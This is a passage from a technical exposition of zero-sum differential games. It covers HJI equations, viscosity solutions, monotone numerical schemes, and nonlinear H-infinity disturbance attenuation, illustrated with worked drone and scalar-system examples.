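The system x' = u + d with |u| ≤ α and |d| ≤ β gives a simpler game with limits on both players. There is no running cost, and the terminal cost is |x(T)|, the final distance from the target. The Hamiltonian is λ(u + d). The controller pushes against the sign of λ at full strength and the adversary pushes with it, so the min-max is −α|λ| + β|λ| and the HJI equation is

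V_t + (β − α)|V_x| = 0, with V(T, x) = |x|.

If β exceeds α, the solution is

V(t, x) = |x| + (β − α)(T − t).

On either side of zero, |V_x| = 1 and V_t = −(β − α), so the two terms cancel. If α exceeds β, it is

V(t, x) = max(|x| − (α − β)(T − t), 0).

The controller can always bring a state that starts within (α − β)(T − t) of the target to the target by time T, so the value there is zero. From farther out, the controller reduces the distance to the target at a net rate of α − β until time T. If the limits are equal, both formulas reduce to |x|.

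With α = 1, β = 1.5, T = 2 and a starting offset of 0.4, the value at time 0 is 0.4 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4. No controller with this thrust limit can rule out a final deviation of 1.4. Raising the limit to α = 1.2 reduces the guaranteed deviation to 1.0, and α = 1.5 reduces it to 0.4. With α = 1.7, the controller can guarantee an exact return to the target.

V has a kink at x = 0 when β exceeds α, so the verification theorem does not strictly apply, but we can check the value directly. If the controller always pushes toward zero at full strength, |x| grows at a rate of at most β − α, so the final distance is at most 1.4. If the adversary always pushes away from zero at full strength, picking either side when x = 0, |x| grows at a rate of at least β − α, so the final distance is at least 1.4.

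The hovering drone of the opening section, with p' = v and v' = u + d, has two states but reduces to nearly the same game. Let the terminal cost be |p(T)|, and let z = p + (T − t)v, the position the drone would reach at time T if nothing pushed on it. The velocity terms cancel when we differentiate z, which leaves z' = (T − t)(u + d). A push therefore matters more the earlier it comes. For β greater than α, the value is

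V = |p + (T − t)v| + ½(β − α)(T − t)².

With the same limits and T = 2, a drone that starts at rest 0.4 from its spot can again guarantee only 1.4. If it starts out moving away at 0.1, it can guarantee only 1.6. The best thrust opposes z rather than p, so a drone to the left of its spot should already be braking if it is moving right fast enough.

### Acting on the value

A designer could read what is achievable from a table of V at every time and state, but choosing a control also requires knowing how V changes between neighbouring states, because the rule u\* minimises an expression that contains V_x. Bernhard points out that many numerical methods aim only to approximate V accurately, while the optimal strategies need an approximation whose gradient also converges.

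The difference can be large. In the game with α = 1, β = 1.5 and T = 2, the approximate value V + 0.01 sin(1000x) never differs from V by more than 0.01. But its slope for positive x is 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which is negative on nearly half of that range, and there the controller pushes the wrong way at full strength. Starting from x = 0.4 against a constant d = 1.5, the state moves at speed 2.5 where the slope has the wrong sign and at 0.5 elsewhere. It ends at about 2.0, while the correct rule guarantees at most 1.4.

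How a gradient error affects the control depends on the game. In the game with quadratic costs, u = −V_x, so an error of 0.1 in the gradient changes the control by 0.1. Yang and colleagues prove that in every game that meets their curvature assumption, the players' best moves change at most in proportion to the change in the gradient, and that stronger curvature makes them less sensitive. With hard limits and no running cost, a single control input depends only on the sign of the gradient. A large error may then do no harm if it leaves the sign unchanged, while a small one can reverse the control where the gradient is close to zero.

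*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids derivatives. For each input, the method computes the next state under each of the two extreme values and compares V at those states. The comparison would still work despite the ripple above if the time step were long enough. With a step of 0.1, the two next states are 0.2 apart, V differs between them by 0.2, and the ripple can change that difference by at most 0.02. With a step of 0.005, the true difference is only 0.01, and the ripple could reverse the choice. Long steps also introduce error, because the method technically breaks the nonanticipative assumption for the disturbance in discrete time. For small steps, its results in two-player games matched those of conventional numerical solvers.

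### Why one path is not enough

Pontryagin's maximum principle is a second method for ordinary optimal control, which follows a single candidate path instead of requiring V at every state. Along that path, a vector λ(t), called the adjoint, takes the place of V_x. The adjoint satisfies λ' = −∂H/∂x, and the control optimises the Hamiltonian H at each instant. Solving these ordinary differential equations takes far less computation than solving a partial differential equation over the whole state space.

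Similar equations can be written for a game, with u minimising the Hamiltonian and d maximising it, and Isaacs integrated equations of this form backwards from the end of the game. Bernhard explains that they are not sufficient on their own when the players use feedback. Unlike the adjoint in optimal control, which is continuous along an optimal path, V_x in a game may jump, and the jumps cannot be located from that path alone.

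For example, suppose a drone's thrust weakens halfway through a flight. Let x' = u + d with terminal cost |x(T)|, T = 2 and β = 1, and let α be 2 until time 1 and 0.5 afterwards. In the second half the adversary is stronger by 0.5, so V(1, x) = |x| + 0.5. In the first half the controller is stronger by 1, so V(0, x) = max(|x| − 1, 0) + 0.5. From x = 0.4, the controller can bring the state to zero by time 1, and the adversary can then push it to 0.5 or −0.5. Along this path, the gradient of V is 0 during the first half and then 1 or −1, depending on which way the adversary pushes.

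The two-sided version of Pontryagin's principle does not yield this solution. The Hamiltonian does not depend on x, so a continuous adjoint λ must be constant, and its final value must have the same sign as x(T) unless x(T) is zero. If λ is positive, the players' choices take x from 0.4 to −0.6 and then to −0.1, which has the wrong sign. If λ is negative, they take x to 1.4 and then to 0.9, which also has the wrong sign. The remaining case, λ = 0, requires the drone to end exactly on target, but the adversary can force it to end 0.5 away.

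Locating such jumps requires constructing all the candidate paths and combining them into feedback rules. Bernhard recounts that much of the early theory consisted of classifying the surfaces where the jumps occur. Isaacs did this, as did John Breakwell, who continued Isaacs's work on particular games. Outside special cases such as linear dynamics with quadratic costs, the alternative is to solve the HJI equation over the entire region of interest. Conventional methods could do this only for three or four state variables.

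## Viscosity solutions: which solution is the value

A solution of the HJI equation over a whole region is a guarantee only if it is the value function. V_x does not exist at a kink, so the equation imposes no condition there. If we skip such points, the equation can have infinitely many solutions.

Take the game x' = u + d with cost |x(T)| again, now with α = 1, β = 0.6 and T = 2. The controller is stronger by 0.4, so the HJI equation is V_t − 0.4|V_x| = 0, with V(2, x) = |x|. Consider the function

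W(t, x) = |x| − 0.4(2 − t).

The function W(x, t) = |x| − 0.4(2 − t) equals |x| at time 2. On either side of zero, W_t = 0.4 and |W_x| = 1, so W satisfies the equation everywhere except at x = 0. But W(0, 0) = −0.8, and a distance cannot be negative. The formula V = max(|x| − 0.4(2 − t), 0) gives the true value there, which is 0.

W is recognizably wrong only because it is negative at (0, 0), while the cost |x(T)| cannot be. If the cost were |x(T)| + 1, the false solution would be 0.2 there, which looks reasonable, although the best security level is 1. W is also one of many false solutions. For any c between 0 and 0.8, the larger of W and −c meets the terminal condition and satisfies the equation except at kinks, so the "guaranteed cost" at (0, 0) could be any number from −0.8 to 0.

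In this game all of these mistakes are unsafe because they understate the cost. Let U be any function of bounded slope that meets the terminal condition and satisfies the equation almost everywhere. Along a straight path with constant speed s, where |s| ≤ 0.4, U changes at the rate U_t + sU_x = 0.4|U_x| + sU_x, which is never negative. So U(t, x) is at most |x + s(2 − t)|, the terminal cost where the path ends. Minimizing over s gives U ≤ V. If the adversary is the stronger player, the same argument gives U ≥ V, so false solutions overstate the cost. In games whose Hamiltonian is neither concave nor convex in the gradient, false solutions can understate or overstate it.

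### Testing a kink with smooth functions

Crandall and Lions (1983), in *Viscosity solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi equations*, proposed a notion of solution that allows kinks. Crandall, Evans and Lions (1984), in *Some Properties of Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, gave an equivalent definition that is easier to use. This definition replaces the missing gradient with the gradients of smooth functions that touch V at the kink. A smooth function φ touches V from above at a point if φ = V there and φ ≥ V nearby, and from below if φ = V there and φ ≤ V nearby.

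For the equation V_t + H(x, V_x) = 0 with the cost given at the final time, a continuous function V is

- a viscosity subsolution if φ_t + H(x, φ_x) ≥ 0 at every point before T where a smooth φ touches V from above;
- a viscosity supersolution if φ_t + H(x, φ_x) ≤ 0 at every point before T where a smooth φ touches V from below;
- a viscosity solution if it is both.

H is H⁺ for the upper value and H⁻ for the lower value. Many papers reverse the two inequalities because they start from a known function at time zero and work forwards. Bernhard keeps the final-time form but multiplies the equation by −1, which has the same effect. The direction matters because W would satisfy the inequalities if they were the wrong way round.

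The inequalities come from Bellman's recursion. Suppose φ touches V from below at (t, x). Replacing V by the smaller φ on the right-hand side of the recursion gives

φ(t, x) = V(t, x) ≥ min over u, max over d of [h L + φ(t + h, x + h f)],

up to an error that vanishes faster than h. Since φ is smooth, we can expand it as we expanded V before, and dividing by h leaves φ_t + H(x, φ_x) ≤ 0. If φ touches from above, the inequality reverses. The value function therefore passes both tests without needing a gradient of its own.

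W fails the second test at x = 0. The first test holds automatically there, because no smooth function can touch a V-shaped corner from above. A smooth function can touch the corner from below with φ_t = 0.4 and any slope p between −1 and 1. The second test requires 0.4 − 0.4|p| ≤ 0, which fails whenever |p| < 1. In the game, no move from x = 0 at time 0 leads to a state with a cost as low as W(0, 0) = −0.8, because the lowest value of W anywhere at time 0.1 is −0.76. W therefore violates the recursion.

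V passes the test. At every time before 2, it is flat near x = 0, so the equation holds there in the ordinary sense. Its kinks are at |x| = 0.4(2 − t), which is 0.8 at time 0. For x > 0, V_t = 0.4 and V_x = 1 outside the kink, and both are zero inside. Crandall and colleagues show that at such a kink it is enough to check the gradients between these two. Those gradients have φ_t = 0.4θ and φ_x = θ for θ between 0 and 1, so φ_t − 0.4|φ_x| = 0, as required.

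A correct solution can have a V-shaped kink at zero. With β = 1.5, the value |x| + 0.5(2 − t) has one and passes the test, because the required inequality −0.5 + 0.5|p| ≤ 0 holds for every slope p from −1 to 1.

The word "viscosity" refers to the small term εV_xx that random noise adds to the equation. This term smooths kinks in the solution, much as friction smooths the motion of a fluid. Souganidis (1983), in *Approximation Schemes for Viscosity Solutions of Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, recounts that Wendell Fleming, Avner Friedman, and Elliott and Kalton added noise to differential games and let it shrink to zero. Crandall and colleagues prove that if the smoothed solutions converge uniformly, their limit is a viscosity solution. That rules out W, because the expected final distance is nonnegative at every level of noise.

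### Existence and uniqueness of the value

Lawrence Evans and Panagiotis Souganidis proved in 1984 that the upper value is the only bounded, uniformly continuous viscosity solution of the upper equation, and the lower value the only one of the lower equation. *Differential Hybrid Games* restates the theorem and includes a proof. The standard conditions, close to those in Lions and Souganidis, are as follows:

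- The control and the disturbance take values in closed, bounded sets.
- The dynamics f and the running cost L are continuous and bounded.
- f and L are Lipschitz in the state: moving the state by a distance r changes them by at most Cr, with one constant C for all controls and disturbances.
- The terminal cost g is bounded and Lipschitz.
- The players use nonanticipative strategies.

Under the Isaacs condition the two equations are the same, so uniqueness makes the upper and lower values coincide.

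The cost |x(T)| is unbounded, but it can be capped. With α = 1 and β = 0.6, the state can move at most 3.2 in two time units, so capping the cost at 10 changes nothing for starting points within 6.8 of zero. Souganidis uses this kind of truncation to cover unbounded costs and dynamics that grow with the state, such as ax + u + kd with bounded inputs. The theorem does not cover games with unbounded inputs, such as the quadratic game x' = u + d/2 of the previous section. The verification theorem applies to that game instead because V is smooth.

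Uniqueness follows from the comparison principle. If U is a subsolution, V is a supersolution and U ≤ V at time T, then U ≤ V at every earlier time. Two viscosity solutions with the same terminal cost are therefore equal, since each is at most the other. The comparison principle also explains the sign of the error in W, which is a subsolution and so lies below the value.

For smooth functions the proof is short. Suppose U exceeds V somewhere, and let δ > 0 be small enough that the maximum of U − V − δ(T − t) is positive. This maximum then occurs before T, and at that point U_x = V_x and U_t − V_t ≤ −δ. Since the state and gradient are the same for both functions, the Hamiltonians cancel when we subtract one inequality from the other. This leaves U_t − V_t ≥ 0, which contradicts U_t − V_t ≤ −δ.

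At a kink, U_x or V_x may not exist. Crandall and colleagues therefore evaluate U at one point x and V at another point y, and subtract a penalty that keeps the two points close together, commonly (x − y)²/ε. At the maximum of U(x) − V(y) − (x − y)²/ε, one smooth function touches U from above at x and another touches V from below at y, both with gradient p = 2(x − y)/ε. The Hamiltonians no longer cancel exactly because they are evaluated at different states. The Lipschitz condition bounds their difference by C|x − y|(1 + |p|), which goes to zero with ε even though |p| may grow. The contradiction then follows as before. The same method bounds the error of a function that satisfies the equation only approximately.

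Games with random noise lead to equations with second derivatives, which need a harder argument. *User's Guide to Viscosity Solutions of Second Order Partial Differential Equations* (Crandall, Ishii and Lions, 1992) is a self-contained account of that theory.

Fleming, Friedman, Krasovskii and others defined the value with different classes of strategies, and Bernhard notes that nobody knew whether their values agreed until viscosity solutions arrived. Each value turned out to satisfy the same equation, whose viscosity solution is unique, so they had to be equal. *Stochastic Perron's method and elementary strategies for zero-sum differential games* (2013) obtains the same characterisation for a restricted class of feedback rules. A designer who needs only the value, not the strategy that achieves it, can therefore mostly ignore the differences between these definitions.

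### Where the conditions fail

Suppose the cost of a flight is 1 if the drone ends more than 0.5 from its target and 0 otherwise. With α = 1, β = 0.6 and T = 2, the value at time 0 jumps from 0 to 1 at |x| = 1.3, so it is not continuous and the theorem does not apply. In this example, we can use the cost |x(T)| instead. Its value is continuous, and it is at most 0.5 at exactly the states where the drone can avoid the cost of 1.

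A jump in the running cost can be worse. Garavello and Soravia (2006), in *Representation formulas for solutions of the HJI equations with discontinuous coefficients*, warn that uniqueness then fails in general. For example, let x' = u with |u| ≤ 1 and no disturbance, and let the running cost L be 0 at x = 0 and 1 everywhere else. The best plan is to go to zero and stay there, so the value is min(|x|, T − t). But T − t, which would be the value if L were 1 everywhere, is also a viscosity solution, because the usual definition for discontinuous costs evaluates each inequality with whichever nearby value of L makes it easier to satisfy. With two time units left and x = 0.5, the two solutions are 0.5 and 2.

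In pursuit games the value can jump even when the data are smooth. A driver may hit a pedestrian who is almost straight ahead, while one slightly further to the side can step clear and force the car to come round again, so the capture time jumps between the two positions. Isaacs called the surfaces that separate capturable from safe states barriers, and Bernhard notes that the capture time is usually discontinuous across other barriers inside the capture zone. On a barrier with normal vector ν, the min-max of ν · f is zero, so each player can stop the state from crossing in the direction that favours the opponent.

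State constraints, such as a wall the drone must not hit, cause a similar difficulty. Let x' = u + d with α = 1 and β = 1.5, and require |x| ≤ 1 throughout. With one time unit left, the value is |x| + 0.5 if |x| ≤ 0.5. If |x| > 0.5, the adversary can force a collision, so the controller cannot guarantee any finite cost. Theorems for constrained games therefore usually assume that a player responsible for a constraint can always steer back inside from its boundary.

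If the dynamics are not Lipschitz, the cost may not be well defined. For example, the equation x' = 2√|x| with x(0) = 0 has the solutions x = 0 and x = t², so after two time units the state could be 0 or 4. Most neural networks avoid this problem because they are built from Lipschitz functions, which makes the whole network Lipschitz. However, the Lipschitz constant C can be very large. The theory guarantees only that the distance between two nearby paths under the same inputs grows by at most a factor of e^(Ct), which is almost 500 million for C = 10 and t = 2. The value function of such a network exists and is unique, but it may be too steep to approximate on any practical grid.

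### How monotone grid schemes find the right solution

To solve the equation on a computer, the standard approach stores V at grid points a distance Δx apart and steps backwards in time by Δt. A plausible formula can go badly wrong. In the game with α = 1 and β = 0.6, suppose we estimate the slope from each point and its right-hand neighbour:

new V(x) = V(x) − 0.4 Δt |V(x + Δx) − V(x)| / Δx.

At the final time V = |x|, so every estimated slope is 1 or −1 and the step lowers every value by 0.4Δt. Each later step does the same, so after two time units the computed value at x = 0 is −0.8. The result is exactly W, and a finer grid does not help.

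A better formula lets the controller move towards the cheapest neighbour:

new V(x) = (1 − r) V(x) + r min{V(x − Δx), V(x), V(x + Δx)}, with r = 0.4 Δt/Δx.

At x = 0 the smallest value is V(0), so V(0) stays at 0. If r ≤ 1, raising any old value never lowers a new one. Schemes with this property are called monotone. The right-hand formula is not monotone, because raising V(Δx) lowers the new V(0), as if making a neighbouring state worse could improve the guarantee.

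Monotonicity plays the same role here as in the derivation of the two tests. It lets us replace the grid values with those of a touching function φ and keep the inequality, so the limit of the scheme passes both tests. The scheme must also be consistent, meaning that for smooth functions it approaches the HJI equation as the steps shrink. Under these and some technical conditions, Souganidis proves that the error is at most K√Δt when the grid spacing shrinks in proportion to the time step Δt. For a given equation and horizon, K depends only on the size and steepness of the terminal cost.

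He proves the same rate for Bellman's recursion itself, with one player moving first in each short interval. This fills the gap in the derivation of the HJI equation, which assumed that V was smooth.

Because of the square root, high accuracy takes a lot of computation. With Δx = Δt = 0.1, the monotone scheme gives 0.086 at x = 0.8 and t = 0, where the true value is 0. With both steps at 0.001, it gives 0.0087. A grid 100 times finer thus reduces the error at the kink only about tenfold, as the theorem allows, but requires 10,000 times as many updates with one state variable and 100 million times as many with three. The error is on the cautious side in this game.

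Neural solvers avoid the grid, but a network that minimises the average residual can converge to a wrong solution, because W satisfies the equation at almost every sampled point. *Low Residuals, Wrong Value* (2026) examines this problem.

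## Disturbance attenuation and its optimal level

A security level holds only for disturbances within a chosen limit, and a reliable limit is often unknown. A designer can instead allow disturbances of any size and bound the ratio of a disturbance's effect to its size. This bound, the attenuation level γ, also comes from an HJI equation.

### Gain as a statement about a game

Engineers compare a disturbance with its effect by measuring the total energy of each, which for a signal d is ∫ |d|² dt. A push of strength 1 that lasts one time unit has energy 1, and a push of strength 2 of the same length has energy 4. The effect consists of the output y = h(x), which lists the quantities the designer wants to keep small, and the control u, which is included so that the measure counts the thrust used.

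Consider the system x' = f(x) + g(x)u + k(x)d, where g and k set how strongly the control and the disturbance act at each state. Let x = 0 be a rest point, with f(0) = 0 and h(0) = 0. van der Schaft (1992), in *L2-Gain Analysis of Nonlinear Systems and Nonlinear State Feedback H∞ Control*, uses the standard definition: a feedback rule has L2-gain at most γ if

∫ (|y|² + |u|²) dt ≤ γ² ∫ |d|² dt

for every disturbance of finite energy and every flight time T, with both integrals taken from 0 to T and the state starting at rest. The square on γ appears because the gain compares the roots of the two energies.

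For example, take x' = u + d with u = −2x and y = x. A constant disturbance d = 1 drives x toward 1/2 and u toward −1, so the combined energy of y and u grows at a rate approaching 1/4 + 1 = 5/4, while the disturbance energy grows at a rate of 1. The gain is therefore at least √1.25 ≈ 1.118. It is also no larger, because in a linear system with one state, the effects of a disturbance that keeps changing sign partly cancel.

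Moving everything to one side of the definition turns it into a game with payoff

J = ∫ (|y|² + |u|² − γ²|d|²) dt.

The adversary may choose a disturbance of any size, but its payoff is reduced by γ² for each unit of the disturbance's energy. The gain is at most γ exactly when no disturbance yields a positive payoff from rest. Zero disturbance yields zero payoff, so a feedback rule that meets this condition has a security level of zero. In a linear system with a linear rule, making a disturbance ten times larger multiplies its payoff by one hundred. Any positive payoff can therefore be made arbitrarily large, so the security level is either zero or infinite.

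Xiang and Shi (2026), in *Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Optimal Control Problems with Markovian Regime Switching and H∞ Constraint*, call such a game soft-constrained because it penalizes the disturbance instead of limiting it. For linear systems with random noise and randomly switching coefficients, they prove that the game's upper value, starting from rest, never rises as γ increases. The threshold on γ above which this value is zero equals the best attenuation level any control can achieve.

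### From frequencies to Hamilton-Jacobi equations

Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, observed that the usual design methods assumed a disturbance with a single known power spectrum. But in audio design, the disturbance might be any of many narrow-band signals between 20 and 20,000 hertz. He therefore proposed choosing the feedback that minimises a weighted measure of the largest amplification.

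For a stable linear system, the largest amplification is the peak of the frequency response. Maas (1996), in *Nonlinear H∞ control*, explains that this peak equals the L2-gain. The L2-gain is defined without reference to frequency, so it also applies to nonlinear systems, which have no frequency response in the ordinary sense.

*H∞ Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Lu and Doyle, 1993) summarises the solution for linear systems that Glover, Doyle and others found in the late 1980s. A controller that receives only noisy measurements can achieve a gain below 1 exactly when two matrix Riccati equations have positive definite solutions whose product has eigenvalues that all have magnitude below 1. If the controller measures the state itself, one Riccati equation is enough.

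Başar and others applied game theory to the linear problem. Game theory already covered nonlinear systems, using Hamilton-Jacobi equations in place of Riccati equations, so Maas found it unsurprising that researchers soon extended H-infinity control to nonlinear systems in the same way. Van der Schaft's 1992 paper did this for controllers that measure the full state.

### Completing the squares

Halving the payoff avoids some factors of 2 and changes nothing else. The Hamiltonian is then

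V_x(f + gu + kd) + ½|y|² + ½|u|² − ½γ²|d|²,

where V_x is a row of numbers. A superscript ᵀ turns a row into a column or a column into a row, and makes no difference when the state is a single number. The control and the disturbance appear in separate terms, so the Isaacs condition holds. The minimising control is u = −gᵀV_xᵀ and the maximising disturbance is d = kᵀV_xᵀ/γ². There is no fixed final time, so V depends only on the state and V_t drops out. Substituting the two choices gives the Hamilton-Jacobi equation

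V_x f + ½ V_x [kkᵀ/γ² − ggᵀ] V_xᵀ + ½|h|² = 0, with V(0) = 0.

This is the HJI equation of the attenuation game. The term with kkᵀ comes from the adversary and the term with ggᵀ from the controller, and a larger γ makes the adversary's term smaller. Replacing "= 0" with "≤ 0" gives the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality. Van der Schaft proves that if a smooth function V ≥ 0 satisfies the equation or the inequality, the closed-loop system under the feedback u = −gᵀV_xᵀ has L2-gain at most γ.

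The proof takes a few lines. Along any path, V changes at the rate V_x f + V_x gu + V_x kd. The inequality bounds the first term, and completing the squares in u and d gives

dV/dt ≤ ½|u + gᵀV_xᵀ|² − ½γ²|d − kᵀV_xᵀ/γ²|² − ½|y|² − ½|u|² + ½γ²|d|².

The feedback rule makes the first square zero. The term with the second square is never positive, whatever the adversary does, so we can leave it out:

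dV/dt ≤ ½(γ²|d|² − |y|² − |u|²).

Integrating from 0 to T and multiplying by 2 gives

∫ (|y|² + |u|²) dt ≤ γ² ∫ |d|² dt + 2V(x(0)) − 2V(x(T)).

If a flight starts at rest, V(x(0)) = 0, and V(x(T)) is never negative, so the gain is at most γ. The term 2V(x(0)) matters only for flights that start away from rest.

### Storage functions and the value of slack

A storage function is a function V ≥ 0 that satisfies the integrated inequality over every stretch of every path. The name comes from Jan Willems's 1972 theory of dissipative systems. V does not have to be a physical energy, but we can think of it as the content of a tank. The disturbance fills the tank at a rate of at most ½γ²|d|², and the output and control drain it at a rate of ½(|y|² + |u|²). Since the tank starts empty and its content never falls below zero, the total outflow cannot exceed the total inflow.

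As in the verification theorem, an inequality is enough, because losing some of the tank's content does no harm. This leaves a designer far more choice than an equation would. Take x' = u + d with u = −2x again, and try V = ½px². This is a storage function for the level γ if

p²/γ² − 4p + 5 ≤ 0.

For γ² = 2, every p between 1.551 and 6.449 satisfies this condition. The range shrinks as γ decreases, and at γ² = 1.25 only p = 2.5 remains. Below that level no p works, which agrees with the gain of 1.118 found from the constant push.

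At the lower end of the range, p = 1.551, V(x) is the available storage, the largest payoff the adversary can extract from a system in state x. At the upper end, p = 6.449, it is the required supply, the adversary's smallest possible net loss in bringing the system from rest to x. Van der Schaft shows that every storage function lies between these two if the disturbance can drive the system to every state.

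He also proves a partial converse of his theorem. Suppose some smooth feedback achieves gain γ, the disturbance can reach every state, and the available storage of the resulting system is smooth. Then this storage satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality, and the feedback computed from it also achieves γ. Repeating this step lowers V towards a solution of the equation, as long as each new V is smooth. For x' = x + u + d with y = x and γ² = 2, starting from p = 5, which satisfies the inequality, gives 4.536, 4.452 and 4.449. The last value agrees with the exact solution to three decimals.

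Storage functions can have kinks or even jumps. *Dissipative Control Systems and Disturbance Attenuation for Nonlinear H∞ Problems* (Frankowska and Quincampoix, 1996) shows that if a continuous feedback rule has a storage function, the function is a viscosity supersolution of the Isaacs equation. The converse is proved under stronger conditions, and the feedback constructed in the proof may be discontinuous.

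A system can have bounded gain and still be unstable. Suppose we add to any of these examples a second state w with w' = w, which the inputs don't affect and the output doesn't depend on. From rest, w stays at zero and the gain is unchanged, but any nonzero initial w grows without limit. Van der Schaft rules this out by requiring that the output and control can both stay at zero only if the state is at rest. V is then positive except at rest, and without a disturbance the state returns to rest from any nearby starting point.

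### The optimal attenuation level

Van der Schaft defines the optimal attenuation level γ\* as the smallest number such that, for every γ above it, some state feedback has gain at most γ. In some systems, no feedback achieves γ\* itself.

The scalar system x' = ax + u + kd with y = x and k > 0 shows both possibilities. With V = ½px², the Hamilton-Jacobi equation becomes

(1 − k²/γ²)p² − 2ap − 1 = 0,

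and the feedback is u = −px. To find the smallest possible γ, it is easier to use the inequality, which requires the left side to be at least zero. Dividing by p² and writing q = 1/p gives

k²/γ² ≤ 1 − 2aq − q² = 1 + a² − (q + a)².

The smallest γ corresponds to the largest value of the right side over positive q. If a is negative, the maximum is at q = −a, so

γ\* = k/√(1 + a²), with u = x/a.

If a is zero or positive, the right side increases towards 1 as q shrinks to zero, but never reaches it. So γ\* = k, and p = 1/q must grow without bound as γ approaches k.

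Both results can be understood by considering a constant push. When the state settles, ax + u + kd = 0, and the point on this line with the smallest x² + u² is at a distance of k|d|/√(1 + a²) from the origin. If a is negative, the system's tendency to return to zero resists part of the push, and feedback can make the system settle at that nearest point. If a is positive, reaching the nearest point would require x to settle on the side the push comes from, which no stabilising rule u = −px can achieve. The control then has to cancel both the whole push and the system's drift away from zero, so its magnitude cannot be less than k|d|. With k = 1 and a = −1, the gain is 1 without feedback, and the best feedback, u = −x, reduces it to 0.707. With k = 1 and a = −2, the best feedback reduces the gain only from 0.5 to 0.447.

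In these examples, a smooth nonlinear rule cannot achieve a lower gain than linear rules can. Van der Schaft proves that if a smooth rule gives a system gain at most γ, then the rule's linear approximation at the rest point gives the system's linear approximation gain at most γ. These systems are linear, so each is its own linear approximation, and the linearized rule meets the same bound on the original system.

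With a = k = 1, the optimal level is γ\* = 1. For γ² = 2, the equation becomes ½p² − 2p − 1 = 0. Its positive solution is p = 2 + √6 = 4.449, so the feedback is u = −4.449x and the system becomes x' = −3.449x + d. A disturbance d = 1 lasting one time unit produces an output energy of about 1.26, below the guaranteed limit of 2. For a very long disturbance, the ratio of output energy to disturbance energy rises to about 1.75, so the actual gain is √1.75 = 1.32, below the guaranteed limit of 1.414.

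Lidström and Rantzer (2015), in *Optimal Distributed H-infinity State Feedback for Systems with Symmetric and Hurwitz State*, prove a matrix version of the result for negative a. They assume that the disturbance acts directly on every state, that the system is stable without control, and that any two states affect each other equally. The temperatures of adjoining rooms, for example, affect each other equally because heat passes through a wall at the same rate in both directions. An optimal feedback for x' = Ax + Bu + d is then u = BᵀA⁻¹x, which reduces to u = x/a for a single state. In an example with three states, this rule and a different one from the standard numerical method both achieve the minimum gain γ\*, so γ\* does not determine the controller uniquely. Their rule needs fewer measurements for some of the controls.

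### Searching over γ

Most systems have no such formula, and designers find γ\* by trial. For a linear system x' = Ax + Bu + Ed with y = Cx, the function V = ½xᵀPx turns the Hamilton-Jacobi equation into the Riccati equation

AᵀP + PA + P(EEᵀ/γ² − BBᵀ)P + CᵀC = 0.

The unknown is now a symmetric matrix P instead of a function. With 100 states, P has 5,050 separate entries, which is manageable, while a grid with ten points per state would have 10¹⁰⁰ points. If every unstable part of the system affects the output, a stabilising linear feedback with gain at most γ exists exactly when the equation has a solution P ≥ 0.

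To find γ\*, we test whether such a P exists for a given γ, then lower γ if it does and raise γ if it does not. For a = k = 1, suppose we know that γ\* lies between 0.5 and 2. The midpoint, γ = 1.25, is achievable because it gives p = 6.02. The next midpoint, 0.875, is not achievable because both solutions are negative. The third, 1.0625, is achievable, with p = 18.0. Each test halves the interval that contains γ\*, so ten tests narrow it to a width of about 0.0015.

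An optimiser can also minimise γ directly, but not with P as the unknown. Lu and Doyle show that for a fixed controller the solutions of the Hamilton-Jacobi inequality form a convex set, so any average of two solutions is also a solution. When the controller is also unknown, the set need not be convex. For linear systems, working with the inverse of P restores convexity, just as q = 1/p simplified the scalar example. The survey *LMI Properties and Applications in Systems, Stability, and Control Theory* (2019) gives the resulting problem, whose unknowns are the matrices Q and F and the scalar γ, with feedback u = FQ⁻¹x. The constraint is a linear matrix inequality, a convex condition that standard software can handle.

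### Solutions that exist only near equilibrium

For a nonlinear system, the natural first step is to solve the Riccati equation of its linear approximation at the rest point. Van der Schaft proves that if a stabilising feedback can give the approximation a gain below γ, the full Hamilton-Jacobi equation has a smooth solution in some neighbourhood of the rest point, though the theorem does not give the neighbourhood's size. The gain bound holds for every disturbance that does not push the state out of this neighbourhood.

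His example is x' = u + xd with y = x. Near zero the disturbance has almost no effect, so the linear approximation is x' = u, which has γ\* = 0. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation of the full system is

V_x²(1 − x²/γ²) = x².

When |x| ≥ γ, the left side is zero or negative while the right side is positive, so neither the equation nor the inequality has a solution there. For |x| < γ, the solution is V = γ² − γ²√(1 − x²/γ²), and the feedback u = −V_x grows without bound as |x| approaches γ. With γ = 0.1, for example, the guarantee holds only for |x| < 0.1, and this region shrinks to a single point as γ approaches γ\*.

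The simpler rule u = −x, which comes from the Riccati equation, has a storage function for the same γ only where |x| is below about 0.71γ. Van der Schaft conjectures that such linear rules never have a storage function on a larger region than the full nonlinear solution does.

Limits on thrust cause a similar problem. In x' = x + u + d with y = x, γ\* is 1 if u is unrestricted. If |u| can be at most 1, a short disturbance can push x from 0 past 1, where the control is too weak to bring it back. The output energy then grows without limit even though the disturbance had finite energy, so no controller has a finite gain over the whole state space. The linear approximation at x = 0 does not show this, because the limit on thrust has no effect near that point.

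Solutions can be extended beyond the linear approximation as power series. The quadratic term comes from the Riccati equation, and each higher term follows from the lower ones through a linear equation. For x' = u + xd, the series begins V = ½x² + x⁴/(8γ²). A truncated series does not solve the equation exactly, so van der Schaft first adds a small extra cost on the state. The truncated series then satisfies the original inequality close enough to the equilibrium.

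### Why designers stop short of the optimum

For the system x' = x + u + d, the loss in average performance as γ approaches γ\* = 1 is easy to calculate. The last column of the table below gives the average of x² + u² when the disturbance is white noise of unit intensity, an idealised random signal whose values at different times are independent.

| γ in the equation | p in u = −px | Actual gain | Average cost under white noise |
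|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary (γ infinite) | 2.41 | 1.85 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 3.10 | 1.55 | 2.53 |
| 1.414 | 4.45 | 1.32 | 3.01 |
| 1.1 | 12.0 | 1.09 | 6.59 |
| 1.01 | 102 | 1.01 | 51.5 |

Choosing γ = 2 instead of ignoring the adversary reduces the gain by 16 per cent and raises the average cost by only 5 per cent, which is a good trade-off. Lowering γ from 1.414 to 1.01 reduces the gain by another 24 per cent but makes the average cost 17 times as large. At γ = 1.01, p = 102, so an error of 0.01 in the measured state changes the thrust by about 1.

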